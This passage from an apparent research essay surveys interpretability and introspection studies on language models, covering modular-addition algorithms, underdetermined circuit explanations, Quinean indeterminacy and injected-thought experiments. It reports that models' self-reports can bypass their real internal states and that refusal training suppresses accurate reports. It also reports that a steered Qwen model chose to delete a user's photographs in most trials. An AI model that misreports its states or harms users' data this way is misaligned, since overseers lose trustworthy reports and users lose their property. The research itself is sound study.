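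If only the chosen answer counts as output, a clock network and a pizza network that always add correctly are extensionally equivalent, like the grammars of Quine's Danish schoolboys. But a pizza network gives the right answer a higher score when the two numbers being added are close together on its circles. An observer who can see the scores therefore has some evidence about the network's algorithm without looking inside.

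McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since disputed the contrast in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that both algorithms are versions of a more general one, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are near one another on some circle, and the overlap between these sets gives the answer.

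*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, examined hundreds of networks, plus two that Zhong and colleagues had published. Even the supposed clock network had the pizza's pattern of midpoints. The study concludes that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as using the clock algorithm.

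Whether the midpoints are there is a question of fact, and the later evidence seems strong. More measurements will not settle whether two versions of a general method count as different algorithms, because that depends partly on how much detail one cares about. Looking inside can also reproduce the original problem on a smaller scale. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established what one layer of the pizza network does by listing its outputs for every input, so they knew that layer only by its behaviour.

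### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual standards for explaining a network's mechanism leave only one explanation. They trained a tiny network to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes. The network could do this by checking for "either, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

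Researchers usually look for such an algorithm in one of two ways. Some first find a circuit that can do the task alone and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues' network had only two hidden layers of three units, so they could try every circuit. They found 85 that worked perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for activations that respond to interventions as the algorithm's intermediate steps would. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two algorithms and found both in the network, with a total of 159 ways to match steps to activations.

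As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one candidate. The researchers acknowledge that language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

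These results don't show that all the explanations are equally good. A circuit that can do the task alone may not be the one that does it in the intact network, and a network may compute the same thing in two places. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation must also show why the parts it omits don't matter. Such standards would probably eliminate many of the rival explanations, but nobody has shown that they would leave only one.

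### What all the physical facts might leave open

Evidence from inside a network can reduce underdetermination. The intervention on the subject's number, for example, rules out a hypothesis that the network's choice of "are" had left open. But if Quine was right about translation, no such evidence can remove indeterminacy, because he argued that it would remain even given every physical fact. For a neural network, those facts include all its weights and the result of every possible intervention.

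Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that appears when a text is about rabbits, and amplifying it makes the model write about rabbits. They label the pattern "rabbit", taking the label from English as Quine's linguist did. But a Quinean can relabel it "undetached rabbit part" and reinterpret everything the model writes to match.

Many philosophers reply that causal structure does fix content. Some theories say a state represents rabbits because rabbits normally cause it, and others because evolution or training preserved it for responding to rabbits. Both kinds rule out Quine's stranger proxies more easily than they rule out rabbit parts. To rule out rabbit parts too, a defender can look at how the state interacts with other states. If a model's counting mechanism goes up by one for each rabbit, someone who prefers "rabbit part" has to reinterpret that mechanism too. That leads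 back to the dispute between Evans and Quine over whether simplicity is evidence of meaning.

Text-only models raise a further difficulty because rabbits affect their states only through words. Some philosophers answer that a model can refer to rabbits by deferring to the people who wrote its training text, as we can refer to Aristotle without having met him. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that this is not enough, because a speaker's intentions are needed to select one meaning from many. One of their examples is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." A person who says this intends "she" to refer to one of the women. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has no such intention, so nothing determines whom "she" refers to.

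Patching might show that a model had linked "she" to Maya, if changing the link changed how the story continued. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could deny that this link is an intention. But if words get their meaning from intentions, a Quinean will ask how intentions get their meaning.

Interpretationists judge an interpretation of a system as a whole. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming it is rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it. On this view, behaviour and the assumption of rationality are all the interpreter needs, and if two interpretations do equally well, there may be no fact about which is right. Ned Block objected with an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would behave intelligently, yet most people would deny that it understands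 anything. An interpretationist must either accept that the machine understands or add a requirement about how a system works internally, which makes looking inside it relevant.

In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), David Chalmers proposes interpreting a model's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside. Finding an active concept of heat doesn't establish that belief, since the model might instead doubt that it is hot or be reading a story about a desert. Chalmers's goal is "thought logging", a record of all a system's relevant attitudes over time, which would be far more informative than a list of active concepts. But researchers would need rules for inferring attitudes from activations, and causal theorists and interpretationists would still disagree about what makes those rules correct.

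### Training a model to describe itself

Asking a model about its internal states would be easier than looking inside it, but feedback can train the model to report a state without ensuring that the state causes the report.

Suppose graders reward models for adding "I'm not sure" to answers that turn out to be wrong. One model might learn to detect uncertainty in its own activations. Another might learn that it usually gets questions about obscure medieval kings wrong, and express doubt about all of them. If the uncertainty and the topic always occur together in training, both models earn the same reward. A researcher could tell them apart by changing the internal uncertainty while keeping the question the same, and checking whether the model still says it is unsure.

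Researchers use the term "causal bypassing" for cases where an intervention leads a model to report an internal state accurately, but by a route that doesn't involve that state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on self-reports caused this. Intervening on the model's internal states during training reduced it, presumably because other cues no longer predicted the right report.

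Models do not always have better access to themselves than an outsider does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes conflicting results. In a study by Binder and colleagues, a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than did a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Asking a model to judge sentences, as a fieldworker asks a speaker, may therefore reveal little about that model's own grammar.

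### Injected thoughts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested self-reports by creating the state that the model had to report. For example, he recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it named the concept and reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it could not infer the injection from its own output.

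With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Without an injection, it made no false reports in 100 trials. Some failures were odd, such as its answer after an injection of "ocean": "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

An injection might just make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions with Opus 4.1, but *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made small models favour "yes" just as much when asked whether people can breathe underwater without equipment.

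*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how training affects a model's ability to detect injections. Before any assistant training, Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1, false reports fell to almost zero only after training on comparisons between better and worse answers. Comparisons on any of the topics tested helped, but training on the better answers alone did not. Feedback on behaviour can therefore make self-reports more accurate even when nobody grades the self-reports.

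Feedback can also suppress accurate reports. In the same study, removing an internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false reports from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) showed a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to a state.

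Noticing an injection is also easier than identifying what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models often detected that something was wrong but guessed a common word like "apple". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, report that models could not reliably distinguish an internal intervention from a change to their input, which suggests they were only detecting something unusual.

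Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, answer that detecting an internal anomaly can still count as introspection. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a prompt and asked three models where it was. The models were right 44, 54 and 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. However, the researchers used only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier tests, and the weakest model named a place in 37 per cent of trials without an injection. They also found small groups of components that affected whether a model reported an injection and which place it named. When they restored some of these components to their values without the injection, the models answered "none" more often. Feedback on reports cannot provide this kind of causal evidence.

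### States that models do not report

Other tests have found almost no ability to introspect. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the computations of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. In more than 78,000 measurements, no model's answers distinguished real changes from sham ones better than chance. Yet the information was present in the two models where Ferrara calibrated the strength of the changes, since probes detected the changes with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes did so almost perfectly.

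A later study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), used a state that other researchers had labelled pain. Those researchers had found a direction in models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. Ferrara amplified this direction while models did neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the direction active during the question hardly helped. At about the strength the original researchers used, no model named pain in more than 1.9 per cent of trials.

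The state still affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80 per cent of trials with the pain direction active, but in at most 29 per cent with a sadness direction. The study also used the same Llama model that had located 44 per cent of Zou and colleagues' injections, so the result of such a test depends heavily on what researchers inject and how they ask about it.

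"Pain" may also be the wrong label for the direction. When Ferrara amplified it and had models complete "I feel:", they used words like "guilty" and "worthless" more often, but never a word for physical pain. The original researchers had reported that the direction responds to harm to the model itself, not to a user's suffering. Ferrara's measurements supported this in some early and middle layers but contradicted it in late ones. So when a model does not say it is in pain, it may be failing to report its state, or the state may not be pain. Without further training, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong either way, because it always answered that nothing had changed.
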